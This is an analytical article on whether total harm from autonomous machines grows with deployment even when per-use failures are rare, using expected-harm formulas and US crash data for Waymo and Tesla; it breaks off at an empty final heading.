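# Does harm from autonomous machines grow with their deployment, even when each failure is rare?

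## What does it mean for harm to grow with deployment?

An autonomous machine, such as a driverless taxi, an aircraft autopilot or a factory robot, carries out a task without a person directing each of its actions. Most of these machines seldom hurt anyone, but as companies put more of them into service, a harm that almost never happens on a given trip or shift can become a regular event across a large fleet. Total harm may not grow if the machines improve fast enough as they spread. If it does grow, whether that is bad also depends on how much harm people would have caused doing the same work.

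The claim that harm grows with deployment looks obvious because it seems to require only multiplying a small risk per trip by the number of trips. Writers addressing the public often list deaths instead of doing this calculation. In *Robots Are Already Killing People*, an essay for The Atlantic, Schneier and Ottenheimer (2023) begin with Robert Williams, whom a one-ton robot killed at a Ford casting plant in 1979. They then cite 41 recorded deaths from workplace robots in the United States between 1992 and 2017, and more than 40 deaths since January 2016 in which official reports implicate Autopilot, Tesla's system for steering and braking. They argue that more advanced AI has only increased the potential for machines to cause harm, and that governments should regulate before the next disaster.

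Their case for regulation can stand without evidence of rising danger, which the list does not provide. The factory deaths come to about 1.6 a year and the Autopilot deaths to about five a year, but the essay doesn't give the number of robots at work or the miles that Teslas drove on Autopilot. Without those figures, nobody can tell whether either machine was becoming more dangerous or only more common. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* that a raw count of incidents depends on how readily people notice and report them, how much the systems are used, and how often a given amount of use leads to harm.

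### Exposure, failure rate and severity

Exposure is the amount of use a machine gets, in miles, hours, flights or operations. The failure rate is the number of harmful events per unit of exposure, such as injury crashes per million miles. Severity is how bad an event is, in some common unit like dollars or deaths. For one kind of failure,

expected harm = exposure × failure rate × severity.

"Expected" has its statistical sense here, the average over many repetitions. Machines fail in more than one way, so the full formula adds up the kinds. With exposure E, and with rate r and average severity s for each kind,

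H = E × (r₁s₁ + r₂s₂ + r₃s₃ + …).

Suppose a fleet drives 100 million miles a year. It scrapes another car once every 100,000 miles, at a cost of $2,000, and seriously injures someone once every 10 million miles, at a cost of $500,000. Over the year, the 1,000 scrapes cost $2 million and the ten injuries cost $5 million. The injuries are a hundred times rarer but account for most of the harm. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026), which uses a similar multiplication to turn a test score into an estimate of real-world loss, also warns that a frequent mild harm may matter less than a rare catastrophe.

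Some versions of the formula break the failure rate into two parts. In *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026), expected loss per decision is the chance that the system fails, times the chance that the failure causes harm, times the severity of the harm. The split is useful because many safeguards change only the chance that a failure causes harm. A fence around a factory robot keeps people out of reach when the arm swings the wrong way, but it doesn't make the arm less likely to do so. The derivation assumes that harm comes only through failures and that more automation leaves the chance of failure unchanged. *R-BED* (2026) drops both assumptions, noting that people can also be harmed by misuse or by a machine that is working exactly as intended. Counting all harmful events, whatever their cause, avoids the first assumption. If a driverless car brakes correctly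 and the driver behind runs into it, the crash is still counted.

### Rare per use, frequent in total

If a machine harms someone once in 10 million operations on average, a site that runs it 1,000 times a day can expect one harm every 10,000 days, or about 27 years. If use of the machine grows to 10 million operations a day worldwide, it will harm about one person a day, even though it is just as reliable as before.

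| Operations per day | Average gap between harms | Expected harms per year | Chance of at least one in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 27 years | 0.04 | 4% |
| 10,000 | 2.7 years | 0.4 | 31% |
| 100,000 | 100 days | 3.7 | 97% |
| 10,000,000 | 1 day | 365 | practically 100% |

The last column comes from the Poisson model, the standard description of rare events that strike independently. Cut the exposure E into n small slices, each with a chance rE/n of a harmful event. The chance that every slice passes safely is (1 − rE/n)ⁿ, and as the slices get thinner this approaches exp(−rE). The chance of at least one event is therefore

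1 − exp(−rE).

The same idea works for a system that acts in separate steps. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) applies it to AI agents, programs that take long strings of actions on their own. If each step has a chance h of a harmful action, the chance of at least one harmful action in T steps is 1 − (1 − h)^T. For small h, the two formulas give nearly the same answer.

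When rE is well below 1, the chance of at least one event is close to rE, so doubling the exposure nearly doubles the chance. At rE = 1, the expected number of events is one, but the chance of at least one is only 63%, so the machine in the example has about a 37% chance of completing its first 10 million operations without hurting anybody. As exposure increases further, the chance approaches 100% and stops being informative, while the expected number of harms keeps rising in proportion to exposure.

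The model assumes that the rate stays constant over the exposure, that one event does not make another more or less likely, and that events happen one at a time. Under those conditions, the yearly count is fairly steady. A fleet with an expected count of 100 harmful events a year will usually have between 80 and 120. Real fleets violate these assumptions because engineers change the software and many machines can share one fault. If the average rate is the same, shared faults don't change the expected total, but they cause harmful events to cluster, with long quiet periods that make the machines look safer than they are.

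### How fast must the rate fall?

So far the failure rate has stood still while exposure grew. Designers normally expect it to fall, and the question becomes whether it falls fast enough. A simple way to put this is to let the rate shrink as a power of exposure. With E as the exposure in a year and k as a constant,

r = k × E^(−b).

A larger b means faster improvement. With severity fixed, total harm in the year is

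H = E × r × s = k × s × E^(1−b).

Everything now turns on whether b is above or below 1. Suppose yearly exposure grows a hundredfold. With b = 0.5 the rate drops to a tenth of its old value, a large improvement by any engineering standard, and total harm still rises tenfold. With b = 1 the rate drops to a hundredth and the total stays level. With b = 1.5 it drops to a thousandth, and the total falls to a tenth. In yearly terms, a fleet whose mileage grows by 50% must cut its failure rate by a third just to hold harm where it was. (If severity changes too, the same test applies to rate and severity multiplied together.)

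Mengesha and colleagues estimated how many conversations a year US users had with chatbots while seeking support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and in how many of them the chatbot encouraged the user or failed to discourage them. The conversations, which are the exposure, rose from about 4 million in 2024 to 12 million in 2025, while those with bad responses rose from about 2.4 million to 4 million. Exposure tripled and the share of conversations with bad responses fell by a little under half, which gives a b of roughly 0.5. Mengesha and colleagues class this trajectory as "mitigating", their label for growing exposure with falling harm per use, but they stress that absolute harm can still be large and growing in such cases.

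The estimate is rough. It applies OpenAI's figures for ChatGPT to every other chatbot, and the researchers' uncertainty model gives "mitigating" a weight of only 59%. Two years of data cannot establish a power law. Nearly all the improvement came late in 2025, when newer models cut the share of bad responses from about 60% to 20% and then to 8%. If the 8% held, conversations would have to pass 50 million a year before bad responses exceeded the 2025 total. So b is best read as a description of how exposure and failure rate changed over some period. It doesn't show that wider use caused the improvement, or that the next tripling will bring another.

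"Total harm" can mean harm per year or harm to date, and only harm per year can fall. A running tally of deaths like the ones in Schneier and Ottenheimer's essay will keep rising even for a machine whose b is well above 1.

### Gross harm, net harm and the worst event

"Does harm grow?" can mean at least three things, and the answers need not agree.

Gross harm, which the exponent b describes, is all the harm in events that involve the machines. Net harm is gross harm minus the harm that would have occurred without the machines. Suppose driverless cars have one injury crash per million miles on roads where human drivers would have had three. At 100 million miles a year, the cars are in 100 injury crashes instead of the 300 human drivers would have had, so net harm is minus 200. At a billion miles a year, they are in 1,000 instead of 3,000, so net harm is minus 2,000. Gross harm and the number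 of crashes avoided have both risen tenfold.

If every machine mile replaces a human mile, and the crashes are equally severe, then

net harm = E × s × (machine rate − human rate).

Wider deployment magnifies the difference between a machine's rate of harm and the human rate, whichever is higher. A machine that is safer than people prevents more harm the more it is used, even if its failure rate never improves, while one that is slightly worse adds harm with every mile. Subtracting the human rate is hard in practice. That rate has to come from the same kinds of road and the same hours, and there is no human rate to subtract for trips that nobody would otherwise have made. Mengesha and colleagues hold that a full analysis must consider net harm, although their own chatbot figures are for gross harm.

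Even if the failure rate and the mix of severities stay fixed, more deployment means more events, and the worst of them tends to be more severe. How much more severe depends on the tail of the severity distribution. If the chance that an event exceeds size x falls off as x^(−a), the typical worst case among N events grows as N^(1/a). With a = 2, a hundred times as many events make the worst one about ten times as bad. For ordinary car crashes this growth soon reaches a limit, because one car can hurt only the people in and around it. The limit is higher when a single fault can reach many machines. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* includes a separate term for this in its product, the "blast radius", meaning how many records, accounts or dollars one action can affect. A faulty update sent to a whole fleet has a blast radius the size of the fleet. The worst event can therefore grow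 with deployment even while both gross and net harm per year are falling.

### Levels of driving automation

Most of the evidence on these questions comes from cars, but the term "self-driving" doesn't reliably describe what a given car does. The usual reference is SAE International's *J3016* (2021), an engineering standard that sorts driving automation into six levels by which parts of the driving the human and the system each do.

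| Level | Steering and speed | Watching the road and responding | Taking over when something goes wrong | Where it works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Driver | Driver | Driver | – |
| 1 | Driver and system | Driver | Driver | Set conditions |
| 2 | System | Driver | Driver | Set conditions |
| 3 | System | System | A person who must be ready | Set conditions |
| 4 | System | System | System | Set conditions |
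| 5 | System | System | System | Everywhere a human could drive |

The important distinction is between Levels 2 and 3. Levels 1 and 2 are driver assistance, so a human has to watch and be ready to act even when the car steers and brakes. Levels 3 to 5 are automated driving systems, which do all the driving while they are on. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, sums up Level 2 as "you drive, you monitor" and Level 4 as "system drives, you ride". Tesla's Autopilot is Level 2, so the deaths in the Atlantic essay happened in cars that a person was supposed to supervise. A driverless taxi is Level 4.

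The level applies to the feature in use at the time, so one car can move between levels during a trip. It also depends on the feature's design, regardless of how people behave. SAE International makes clear that a driver who stops watching the road is still the driver. A Level 4 system can get human help and still do the driving. In one of the standard's examples, a driverless car stops for an object in its lane. A remote assistant looks through the car's cameras, sees an empty bag and tells the car to go on.

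### The Standing General Order

The main public record of crashes involving these systems in the United States comes from NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, first issued in June 2021. The order requires named manufacturers and operators, 106 of them as of May 2026, to report certain crashes if the system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before impact.

Crash-reporting rules differ by type of system. For both Level 2 driver assistance and automated driving systems, NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), in force since June 16, 2025, requires companies to report within five days any crash in which someone dies or goes to a hospital, an air bag deploys, or a vehicle hits a pedestrian, cyclist or other person outside a car. For automated driving systems, companies must also report crashes in which a vehicle is towed and, once a month, many that only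 damage property. Reports on driverless fleets therefore include minor collisions that makers of driver assistance don't have to report. The 2025 amendment also changed the reporting thresholds, so counts from before and after it took effect aren't directly comparable.

Companies also differ in how much they know about their cars' crashes. A company whose cars send back data automatically may learn of a crash within minutes, while one whose cars don't may hear of it from the owner or never. NHTSA cautions that the company with better data may therefore appear to have more crashes.

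The order's most important gap for any question about growth is that companies need not report how many vehicles they run or how far those vehicles travel. When commenters raised this in 2026, NHTSA declined to add mileage, saying in *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) that the order is an "early-warning mechanism" for finding defects, not a way to compare technologies. The agency plans to make the order a permanent regulation. In *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation*, Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) conclude that the reports alone cannot support a comparison of risk between systems, because a fleet that drives more has more chances to crash. The mileage has to come from another source, usually the operators, who, as Lin and colleagues note, hold the most complete records and may also have an interest in the result.

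## Have driverless-car crashes risen with the miles driven?

Reported crashes of automated driving systems in the United States nearly doubled from 2024 to 2025, while the miles those systems drove more than tripled. These figures come from Mengesha and colleagues, who applied the method they used for chatbots to cars. They found 537 incidents with injury or property damage in the Standing General Order data for 2024 and 1,021 for 2025, most of them involving damage only. They put the mileage at about 57 million in 2024 and 187 million in 2025. The rate fell from 9.4 incidents per million miles to 5.4.

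Exposure grew by a factor of 3.3 and the failure rate dropped to 0.58 of its old value, so

b = −ln(0.58) / ln(3.3) ≈ 0.46.

Because b is below 1, the yearly number of crashes grows with mileage, in proportion to mileage raised to the power 0.54. If the pattern continued, each doubling of the miles would raise yearly crashes by about 45%. But both the mileage and the crash counts have problems that could greatly change the estimate of 0.46 for b.

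### Estimating the miles

The order doesn't collect mileage, so Mengesha and colleagues estimated it from other sources. The Autonomous Vehicle Industry Association, a trade group, had published running totals for the industry: 44 million miles by about June 2023, 70 million by June 2024 and 145 million by May 2025. By assuming that miles accumulated at a steady rate between those dates, they estimated 57 million miles for 2024.

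They had no industry total for most of 2025, and they thought a straight-line projection would be too low because fleets were expanding quickly. They used mileage from Waymo, the driverless-taxi company that drives the most driverless miles in the country. Waymo announced its 100 millionth driverless mile in July 2025 and its 200 millionth in February 2026, which suggests about 170 million by the end of 2025. Waymo's data page lists 170.7 million, which supports that estimate.

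The whole industry's mileage was harder to estimate than Waymo's. Waymo accounted for about 49% of the industry's miles as of May 2025, but 68% of the crash reports. The researchers averaged the two shares to estimate that the industry has driven roughly 300 million miles to date, including 187 million in 2025.

The 68% is the weak point because a share of crashes equals a share of miles only if Waymo's cars crash exactly as often per mile as everyone else's, and nobody knew in advance whether they did. Redoing the sum with each share on its own shows roughly how much the result depends on the choice.

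| Waymo's assumed share of the miles | Industry miles in 2025 | Incidents per million miles | b |
|---|---|---|---|
| 49% | 234 million | 4.4 | 0.55 |
| Average of the two, as published | 187 million | 5.4 | 0.46 |
| 68% | 137 million | 7.5 | 0.27 |

The rate falls in every row, but by anything from a fifth to a half.

Mengesha and colleagues express their uncertainty through a classification based on two trends, exposure and harm per unit of exposure. Harm is "escalating" if both rise, "mitigating" if exposure rises while harm per unit falls, "concentrating" if exposure falls while harm per unit rises, and "receding" if both fall. They decline to classify it when either trend is nearly flat, within about 5%.

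They estimate probabilities by drawing each of the four inputs (crashes and miles, in each year) at random from a range, classifying the result and repeating. They set the widths of the ranges by rough judgment, assuming that the true crash counts lie within about 10% of the recorded ones and the true mileages within a factor of 1.5, which for 2025 means 125 to 280 million miles. On these assumptions, driverless-car crashes have a 91% probability of being "mitigating", 7% of being unclassifiable and 2% of being escalating.

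When exposure is rising, "mitigating" means only that b is above 0, so the total number of crashes may or may not have grown. The evidence on whether it grew is much firmer than 91%, because it depends only on the two crash counts and not on the mileage.

### The reporting change of June 2025

The two counts don't cover quite the same crashes because the third amendment to the Standing General Order changed the reporting rules on June 16, 2025, almost halfway through the second year. Before then, operators of automated driving systems had to report even trivial property damage. NHTSA now requires a report of a minor crash only if the damage is likely to exceed $1,000, the automated car was the only vehicle involved, or it struck another vehicle or object. More serious crashes, such as those that send someone to a hospital, must still be reported whatever the damage.

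*NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous Vehicles*, a summary by the law firm Sidley, gives an example of a crash that a company had to report under the old rule but not under the new one. Another driver hits an automated car and does less than $1,000 of damage, nobody goes to a hospital and no vehicle needs a tow. NHTSA wanted to filter out collisions in which someone else hit a stationary automated car, because "fender benders" seldom helped it find defects.

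The same amendment ended a requirement that several companies, such as a car's manufacturer and its operator, report the same crash. Mengesha and colleagues note that one crash can appear in the data more than once. Any duplicates left in their counts would inflate the 2024 figure more than the 2025 figure. Both changes therefore lower the 2025 figure and make the rate appear to fall faster than it did.

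How much faster can only be estimated. For the rate to have stayed at 9.4, companies would have had to report about 1,760 incidents in 2025, some 740 more than the 1,021 in the data. Suppose 600 of the 1,021 came after June 16, which is plausible for the last six and a half months of a year in which fleets were growing. To account for the entire fall in the rate, the new rule would then have had to exclude 740 of the 1,340 crashes in that period, or 55%.

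That seems too many. In 43% of the collisions Waymo had reported through December 2025, excluding those with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, every vehicle's speed changed by less than 1 mph, which usually means dents and scratches. The rule exempts only some of these, because Waymo must still report collisions in which its own car hit something. A loss of a third is more plausible, and would put the 2025 total at about 1,320 incidents and the rate at 7.1 per million miles. b would then drop from 0.46 to about 0.24. The probability of "mitigating" would fall below 80%, because a shortfall that large is far outside the 10% error the researchers allowed for in the crash counts.

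So the change in the rule probably explains part of the fall in the rate, perhaps half. It can't explain the rise in the total, because it makes that rise look smaller than it was. A study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurer-funded research group, reduced the problem by counting only crashes that a person would typically report to the police. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) puts Waymo's rate of such crashes 68% below that of human drivers.

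Even under the narrower rule, NHTSA expects companies to report about 5,425 crashes of automated driving systems a year, five times the number for 2025. The agency made this estimate to work out how much paperwork the order imposes, not to forecast traffic. At the 2025 rate of reported crashes per mile, the vehicles would have to travel about a billion miles a year to reach that number.

### Los Angeles

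Counting one company's crashes in one county avoids guesswork about market shares. Waymo's cars were in 69 crashes in Los Angeles County in 2024. KFI AM 640's *Robotaxi Accidents Rise In L.A., Data Show Safer Driving* (2026) gives 219 for 2025 and 186 for 2026 up to early October, and adds that more than 80% of the crashes injured nobody. *Waymo triplicó los choques de sus robotaxis en Los Ángeles* (Enrico, 2026) reports that the crash rate per mile fell over the same period. Waymo makes the same point to its critics, according to *Waymo Robotaxi* (Song, 2026). *What experts say about LA's autonomous cars and their safety record* (Perez, 2026) also describes an improving record, but adds that "there are caveats".

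One caveat is that Waymo reported only about 5.0 million rider-only miles (miles with no human driver in the vehicle) in Los Angeles in 2024. Waymo put the running total at 37.9 million by December 2025, which leaves about 32.7 million for 2025. On these figures, the crash rate would be 13.7 per million miles in 2024 and 6.7 in 2025. Mileage rose by a factor of 6.5 and crashes by a factor of 3.2, so b, the exponent by which the crash rate falls as mileage grows, would be about 0.38.

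A rate based on few miles can be far off by chance, but 69 crashes are enough to limit that error. If crashes follow the Poisson model, the 2024 figure is compatible with a true rate of about 11 to 17 crashes per million miles, and even the low end is well above the 2025 rate.

A more serious possibility is that the crashes and the miles don't cover the same driving. The Standing General Order also covers cars with a human safety operator aboard, which companies use when they test in a new area. If the 69 crashes include some of those cars, leaving out their miles inflates the first year's rate. This would explain the whole drop only if about 35 of the 69 crashes happened outside rider-only driving. The change in the reporting rule also matters, because the old rule covered all of 2024, the new one covers all of 2026, and each covered part of 2025.

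The rate for 2026 depends on when the crash count ends. Waymo had driven 51.8 million miles in Los Angeles by the end of March, and the company reports 67.1 million by the end of June. The 186 crashes can't include all of September's, because companies have until the 15th of the following month to report minor ones. If the count ran to the end of August and the summer's mileage matched the spring's pace, the rate would be about 4.7 crashes per million miles. If it ended in June, the rate would be 6.4, barely lower than in 2025. Either way, Los Angeles was heading for more Waymo crashes in 2026 than in any previous year.

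Injury crashes in Los Angeles have risen more nearly in proportion to miles driven than crashes of all kinds have. Waymo reports 0.90 injury crashes per million miles there through December 2025, or about 34 crashes, and 0.86 through June 2026, or about 58. The first half of 2026 therefore added about 24 crashes over 29.2 million miles, a rate of 0.82. That is only about a tenth below the average through 2025, whereas the rate for crashes of all kinds halved between 2024 and 2025. The comparison is loose because the periods differ, but it suggests that much of the drop in the overall rate came from minor collisions, which are also the crashes the new rule affects.

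### Waymo's injury crashes across all its cities

Injury crashes are a better test than crashes of all kinds, because people care more about them and the $1,000 threshold excludes few of them. The text of the order does seem to exempt some minor ones, although Waymo states that companies must report every crash with an alleged injury. For example, if another car bumps a Waymo and does less than $1,000 of damage, and a passenger complains of a sore neck but doesn't go to a hospital, neither reporting requirement seems to apply.

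Waymo's data page gives running totals of miles and crashes, regardless of who was at fault. It leaves out crashes in which nothing touched the Waymo or it was properly parked. Two versions of the page, one with data through December 2025 and the other through June 2026, show how the totals grew over six months.

Waymo's total injury crashes rose from 122 in the first version of its page to 183 in the second. Through December 2025, Waymo counted 544 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance, a reduction of 81.69%. Human drivers would therefore have had 544 / 0.8169 ≈ 666, and Waymo had 666 − 544 = 122. The second total comes from the same calculation with the later figures. Multiplying each city's rate by its miles produces the same two totals. Adding up the injury crashes that Waymo lists by type gives lower sums, 111 and 167, because the list shows only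 nine of Waymo's eleven crash types.

| Running total | Through December 2025 | Through June 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rider-only miles | 170.7 million | 271.3 million | 59% |
| Injury crashes, listed types only | 111 | 167 | 50% |
| Injury crashes, all | 122 | 183 | 50% |
| Crashes with an air bag deployed in any vehicle | 48 | 80 | 67% |
| Crashes with a serious injury or death | 3 | 3 | 0% |

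The later version adds 8.6 million miles and about seven injury crashes in Atlanta, which the earlier version left out. Without Atlanta, the totals are 176 injury crashes in 262.7 million miles, so the four older cities had 54 injury crashes in 92.0 million miles in the first half of 2026. That is 0.59 per million miles, compared with 0.71 for all the earlier driving. At the earlier rate, there would have been 66 injury crashes.

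That is a fall of 18%, but the numbers are small enough that it could be chance. A 95% confidence interval for the change runs from a fall of 40% to a rise of 13%. A shift of miles toward safer cities doesn't explain the fall, because the rate of new injury crashes was below the earlier average in each of the four cities. If anything, the shift in miles raised the overall rate, because Los Angeles, which has the highest injury rate of the four, supplied about a third of the new miles, up from 22% of the earlier ones.

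A power law fitted to these running totals gives a b of about 0.15, which suggests that injuries have grown nearly in proportion to miles driven. This b isn't strictly the same as the earlier one, because it uses miles to date instead of miles per year. For the national count of all incidents, b was 0.46 before any correction and about 0.24 after a rough allowance for the reporting change.

Air bag crashes grew slightly faster than the miles. In the four older cities, they rose from 0.28 per million miles to 0.33 in the new driving, which is also well within the range of chance. This measure is useful because whether an air bag deployed doesn't depend on what anyone later claims about an injury. It also helps with a problem in counting exposure by the mile. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, reports that nearly half the miles Waymo now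 drives in California carry no passenger. If that share has been growing, injuries per mile would tend to fall even if the cars drove no differently, because fewer people would be aboard. Waymo replies that it counts injuries to anyone in the crash, inside its cars or out, and that its air bags deploy whether or not the car is occupied.

Most of the additional injury crashes were rear-end collisions, which rose from 57 to 88 and accounted for 31 of the 56 added in the listed types. Injury crashes with pedestrians rose from five to seven and those with cyclists from seven to nine, while single-vehicle crashes stayed at two. The published totals don't separate rear-end collisions in which a Waymo was hit from those in which it hit another vehicle.

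Waymo counted three crashes that seriously injured or killed someone through December 2025, and the total was still three after another 100 million miles. At the earlier rate, about 1.8 more would be expected in those miles, and the Poisson model gives a 17% chance of seeing none. The latest count may also be incomplete, because Waymo marks a case "unknown" until it has a police report to confirm a serious injury. The unchanged count is good news, but it is still weak evidence on whether such crashes will increase in proportion to mileage.

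### California's collision reports

California's own records began before Waymo's growth. State law requires every company that tests autonomous vehicles on public roads to report each collision within ten days and its total autonomous miles once a year. In *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026) used these reports to check the AI Incident Database, a public collection of incidents drawn mostly from the news. They used methods from epidemiologists, who have long had to track diseases from late and incomplete case reports.

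From December 2020 to November 2024, the four years with mileage data, the monthly incident rate was essentially flat, falling by 0.023 incidents per million miles each month, or about 1.1 per million over the whole period. This decline is not statistically significant (p = 0.274), meaning that if the true rate had never changed, a slope at least this steep would still appear about 27% of the time.

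Abraham and colleagues conclude that growth in deployment, not growth in risk, drives the number of incidents, but their data are too thin to support this. The count is flat, so there is no increase for deployment to explain. If incidents did stay level while mileage grew, b would be close to 1, much higher than in any of the later figures. The fleet also changed over the period. Cruise, a rival of Waymo's, expanded in California in 2022 and left the market after one of its cars struck and dragged a pedestrian in October 2023. In reasoning about how an expert panel would read the news reports, the researchers assume that companies seldom make their cars less safe, so that incidents follow the miles. That assumption may well be right, but it can't also count as a finding.

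The paper by Abraham and colleagues shares three authors with the one by Mengesha and colleagues, but its label for driverless cars is close to the opposite of "mitigating". It sorts harms into six phases and places autonomous vehicles, as of February 2025, in "Rapid Expansion", which it defines as incident rates rising faster than deployment. It based this placement on raw counts of incidents in the news database, and the mileage data had ended three months earlier, so growth in the fleet alone could have produced the label. Abraham and colleagues warn against treating such labels as definitive. When they applied the six phases separately to the news database and to California's collision reports, the two sources gave the same phase in only 15% of months, compared with the 10% expected by chance.

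## Why does the failure rate change as machines spread?

Driverless cars have mostly crashed less often per mile as they drove more, but the rate has fallen too slowly to stop the number of crashes from rising. Wider deployment helps lower the rate because, with more machines running, engineers find faults sooner and can correct each one in the whole fleet. But it also takes machines to harder places and into situations that no test included, and people who supervise a machine may watch it less closely once it rarely makes mistakes.

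### Correcting a fault in every machine

When engineers fix a fault in driverless-car software, they can update every car within weeks, including cars that have never had the problem, whereas a human driver who learns from a near miss doesn't make anyone else safer.

A larger fleet also meets each problem sooner. If a fault appears once every 10 million miles, a fleet that drives 100,000 miles a week will take about two years to encounter it, and one that drives two million will take five weeks. NHTSA reasoned similarly in October 2025, when it began investigating a Waymo that had driven around a stopped school bus. Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week, so NHTSA thought similar incidents had probably already happened.

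The time it takes to correct a fault matters more as the fleet grows. Suppose engineers notice a fault the first time it harms someone and need D weeks to correct it in every car. If the fleet drives m miles a week and the fault causes λ harms per mile, then

expected harms from the fault = 1 + λ × m × D.

Suppose a fault causes one harm per 10 million miles, the fleet drives two million miles a week, and correcting the fault takes eight weeks after the first harm. The fault then causes an average of 2.6 harms before it is corrected. A fleet ten times as large would find the fault in a tenth of the time, but the fault would cause an average of 17 harms if the correction still took eight weeks. To keep the harm per fault constant, a company must shorten the delay by the same factor as it increases its weekly mileage.

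New software can also bring new faults. Phil Koopman, a specialist in autonomous vehicle safety, argues in *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?* that any software update, change of equipment or expansion into a new area can make past safety data a worse guide to future safety.

### Harder roads

Companies tend to start on roads their machines handle well and then move to harder ones. This can raise the average failure rate even if the machines have improved on every kind of road. In the invented example below, a fleet doubles its mileage and drives all the extra miles in cities.

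| | Miles, year 1 | Crashes | Per million miles | Miles, year 2 | Crashes | Per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highways | 80 million | 16 | 0.20 | 80 million | 12 | 0.15 |
| City streets | 20 million | 20 | 1.00 | 120 million | 96 | 0.80 |
| All roads | 100 million | 36 | 0.36 | 200 million | 108 | 0.54 |

The crash rate fell by a quarter on highways and by a fifth in cities, but the overall rate rose by half because city streets, where crashes are more frequent per mile, went from a fifth of the miles to three fifths. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox. Crashes tripled while mileage doubled, so b, the exponent that describes how fast the rate falls as exposure grows, is negative.

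Conversely, a shift toward easy roads would make a machine appear to be improving. Comparing failure rates on the same type of road removes this problem only if the types are narrow enough, because "city streets" can mean quiet suburbs one year and crowded downtowns the next.

### Tesla's driver assistance

The newsletter Motorhead makes this kind of argument about Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, in *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (2026). FSD is Level 2 driver assistance, despite its name. Motorhead reports that the non-highway share of FSD miles rose from 36% in Tesla's November 2025 report to 42% in its October 2026 report. Federal data for the first nine months of 2026 show 414 non-highway crashes in which an air bag deployed, up 186% from a year earlier, and 536 on highways, up 160%. Motorhead concludes that crashes have grown faster than miles.

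Tesla's mileage also grew, by an estimated factor of 2.3 to 2.9 between the first nine months of 2025 and the same months of 2026. Teslarati (2026) puts FSD miles at 4.25 billion for all of 2025, which implies about 3.0 billion in the first nine months if use grew steadily. Electrek reports that use rose from about 14 million miles a day at the start of 2026 to 29 million by late April. The nine-month total for 2026 would be about 7.1 billion miles if daily use stopped growing in April and 8.7 billion if it kept growing at the same pace.

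| | Air bag crashes, Jan–Sep 2025 | Jan–Sep 2026 | Growth | Estimated change in crashes per mile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highways | 206 | 536 | 2.6 times | 0% to +23% |
| Other roads | 145 | 414 | 2.9 times | −15% to +5% |
| All roads | 351 | 950 | 2.7 times | −6% to +16% |

On these figures, growth in mileage accounts for most of the extra crashes, and the overall rate may have risen moderately or fallen slightly. The shift toward city driving explains little, because even if city miles were three times as dangerous as highway miles, increasing their share from 36% to 42% would raise the average rate by only 7%. The crash rate also seems to have changed more favorably in cities than on highways, the opposite of what Motorhead's emphasis on city driving would suggest.

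Motorhead's crash counts cover all of Tesla's driver assistance, including Autopilot, while the miles are for FSD alone. If drivers have been switching from Autopilot to FSD, total assisted miles grew more slowly than FSD miles, and the crash rate for all Tesla driver assistance rose more than the table shows.

Tesla's own crash count is higher than the federal data imply. In November 2025 the company reported 715 major collisions in more than 3.6 billion North American miles, or one per 5.11 million miles, according to Tesla North's *Tesla Adds Real-Time FSD Miles Counter With Big Safety Claims* (2025). That is about ten months of driving at the average pace of 2025. The federal figures imply only 351 air bag crashes in nine months, even though they also cover Autopilot. Either Tesla's "major collisions" include many crashes in which no air bag deployed, or the federal data for 2025 missed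 some crashes. If reporting then improved in 2026, part of the apparent surge came from better reporting.

By early 2026 Tesla's figure had improved slightly, to one major collision per 5.30 million miles, and was about the same in the spring. Motorhead says Tesla's later reports show a decline. The early-2026 figure covers the previous 12 months, so a recent change would take a while to show.

Tesla says FSD makes driving safer on every class of road. In its *Article 39* dashboard, the company claims 40–69% fewer major collisions per mile than in manually driven Teslas with active safety features such as automatic braking. According to EVwire, the reduction is smallest on local streets and largest on arterial roads. Tesla also claims year-over-year improvement on roads other than highways, which is compatible with the table. But a low crash rate could still be rising, and critics dispute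 Tesla's comparisons. In *New Tesla FSD safety data*, Koopman calls Tesla's separation of highways from other roads a good start, but objects that its "US Average" represents cars more than 12 years old, many without modern safety features. Senator Markey's office complained in a letter of a "distorted picture of FSD safety".

Tesla also runs a small fleet of driverless taxis on a modified version of FSD. Motorhead counts three driverless crashes a month from May to July 2026, then nine in August and six in September. If the expected number were still three, the chance of nine or more in a month would be about 0.4% under the Poisson model. But a growing fleet could account for much of the jump, and this can't be checked because the fleet's mileage, nearly two million miles in total through September, isn't broken down by month.

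### Drivers who stop watching

A Level 2 car usually crashes through its own error only if the driver also fails to correct it. Its rate of such crashes is therefore

system errors per mile × share of errors the driver misses.

When a machine makes fewer errors, the person supervising it may catch a smaller share of them. Suppose a car makes a dangerous error every 1,000 miles and its driver misses one in 2,000 of them, which gives one crash per two million miles. Engineers then reduce the error rate to one every 10,000 miles. Someone who drives 1,000 miles a month now sees an error every ten months instead of every month, and has less reason to keep watching. If that driver now misses one error in 100, the car crashes once per million miles, twice as often as before. With unchanged attention, it would have crashed once per 20 million miles.

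Tesla's crash rate may have risen on highways, where driving is often monotonous, which would fit this pattern. A change in who uses the system could also explain such a rise. Teslarati attributes part of the growth in FSD mileage to free trials, which bring in people with little experience of the system's mistakes. Crash counts can't distinguish between these explanations, because they leave out the errors that drivers caught in time.

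Tesla reports that driver fatigue is 67% lower with FSD. That is relevant, but it doesn't show that drivers are paying attention, since a well-rested driver can still be looking at a phone. Tesla promises fewer collisions only "under your active supervision".

### Hazards that are each very rare

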